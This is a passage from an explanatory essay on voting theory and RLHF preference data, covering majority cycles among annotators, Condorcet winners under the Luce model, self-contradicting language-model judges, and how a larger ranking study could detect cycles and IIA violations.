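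These results support Maskin's argument, but the average gains were small because majority voting's average distortion was already within a few per cent of 1. The highest average, with two voters and two alternatives, was about 1.11. The gap between the rules was wider when Delemazure and colleagues looked only at the worst pair in each profile.

However, the Borda count had higher average distortion than majority voting when voters and alternatives lay on a single line. Real elections may be close to this case if Barbaro and Kurella are right that voters judge parties mainly by left–right distance. The simulations drew the alternatives at random, so they didn't test what happens when somebody deliberately adds near-copies of an alternative.

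### More responses, more cycles

There seems to be no comparable survey of how often majority preferences form cycles when people judge chatbot responses. On the theoretical side, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

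With three annotators under impartial culture, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we divide n responses into n/3 separate sets of three, the chance that none of the sets is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3), which is about 15 per cent for 99 responses and 0.3 per cent for 300. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, because many other sets of three could also form one.

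The paper extends the result to the *Luce model*, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to these weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The proof requires all the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits, however many responses there are.

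Under the same assumptions, Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the chance that one exists shrinks like 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many responses make it about a tenth as likely. With many annotators, the chance shrinks at a rate close to 1/n.

The paper concludes that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, but its own model doesn't support that conclusion for a whole population. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of ln λᵢ for each response i, so a reward model could represent the population's preferences perfectly.

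The cycles come from sampling a few people. Suppose responses A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Then 67 per cent of the population prefer A to B, 67 per cent prefer B to C, and 80 per cent prefer A to C. A panel of three random annotators will still produce a majority cycle 2.5 per cent of the time. With more annotators, this chance falls towards zero for any fixed list of responses with unequal weights.

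So the theorem is a good reason to distrust majorities from small panels that compare many responses. It doesn't show how often the wider public has cyclic preferences, because that depends on whether people fall into groups with conflicting values, as in the Condorcet cycle, and the Luce model has no such groups.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Developers also use language models to judge responses. A single model's judgments can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. This differs from a Condorcet cycle, in which each person's ranking is consistent but the majority preferences form a cycle.

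Random errors alone can make a judge intransitive. Suppose a judge believes that A is better than B and B is better than C, but reports each comparison correctly only with probability p. Its three answers form a cycle if only the comparison of A and C is wrong, or if only that comparison is right. The total probability is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore contradicts itself on 9 per cent of such sets, and one that answers at random does so on 25 per cent. A measured rate of intransitivity means little without knowing how often the judge changes its answer to the same question.

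Researchers can test whether a judge's cycles are noise by asking about each pair many times, in both orders. If the judge's most common answers are consistent, the cycles were noise, and averaging removes them. If those answers still form a cycle, the judge is probably using different standards for different pairs, such as accuracy for A and B but length for B and C. Collecting more answers from the same judge won't remove that kind of cycle.

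A judge's ranking can also depend on which responses are on the list. Zhao, Wang and Peng, as described by Sana and colleagues, removed correct answers from lists ranked by language models and measured how much the order of the rest changed. This tests the consistency of one judge, whereas Arrow's condition applies to a rule that combines several judges' rankings.

### What would reveal a cycle among people?

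Most preference datasets can't show whether majorities cycle. Xiao and colleagues point out that some public datasets contain only two responses per prompt, which makes a cycle impossible. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels for that prompt are always consistent, even if votes from more people would have produced a cycle.

If a different person labels each pair, the data can contain cycles even when the majority preferences don't. Single labels sometimes produced such cycles for Maskin's first profile.

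A better dataset would need many people to judge the same responses. At the usual threshold of two standard errors, distinguishing a two-to-one majority from an even split takes about 36 people, a 60 to 40 majority takes 100, and a 55 to 45 majority takes 400.

Suppose researchers chose 100 prompts, some routine and some divisive, sampled eight responses to each, and had 400 people rank all eight. Each prompt would provide 56 sets of three responses, for a total of 5,600. The researchers would expect three or four cycles if cycles were as rare as in Barbaro and Kurella's elections, and about 350 if they were as common as under impartial anonymous culture. Having some people rank the same list twice would show how much of the disagreement was due to carelessness.

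With complete rankings, the researchers could also remove any response and recalculate the result under each rule, as Sana and colleagues did. To test Arrow's condition directly, they could show a random half of the annotators a fact-check of response z and fit a separate reward model to each half. If both halves compared x and y the same way but the two models ranked them in opposite orders, that would be a violation of IIA in real data.
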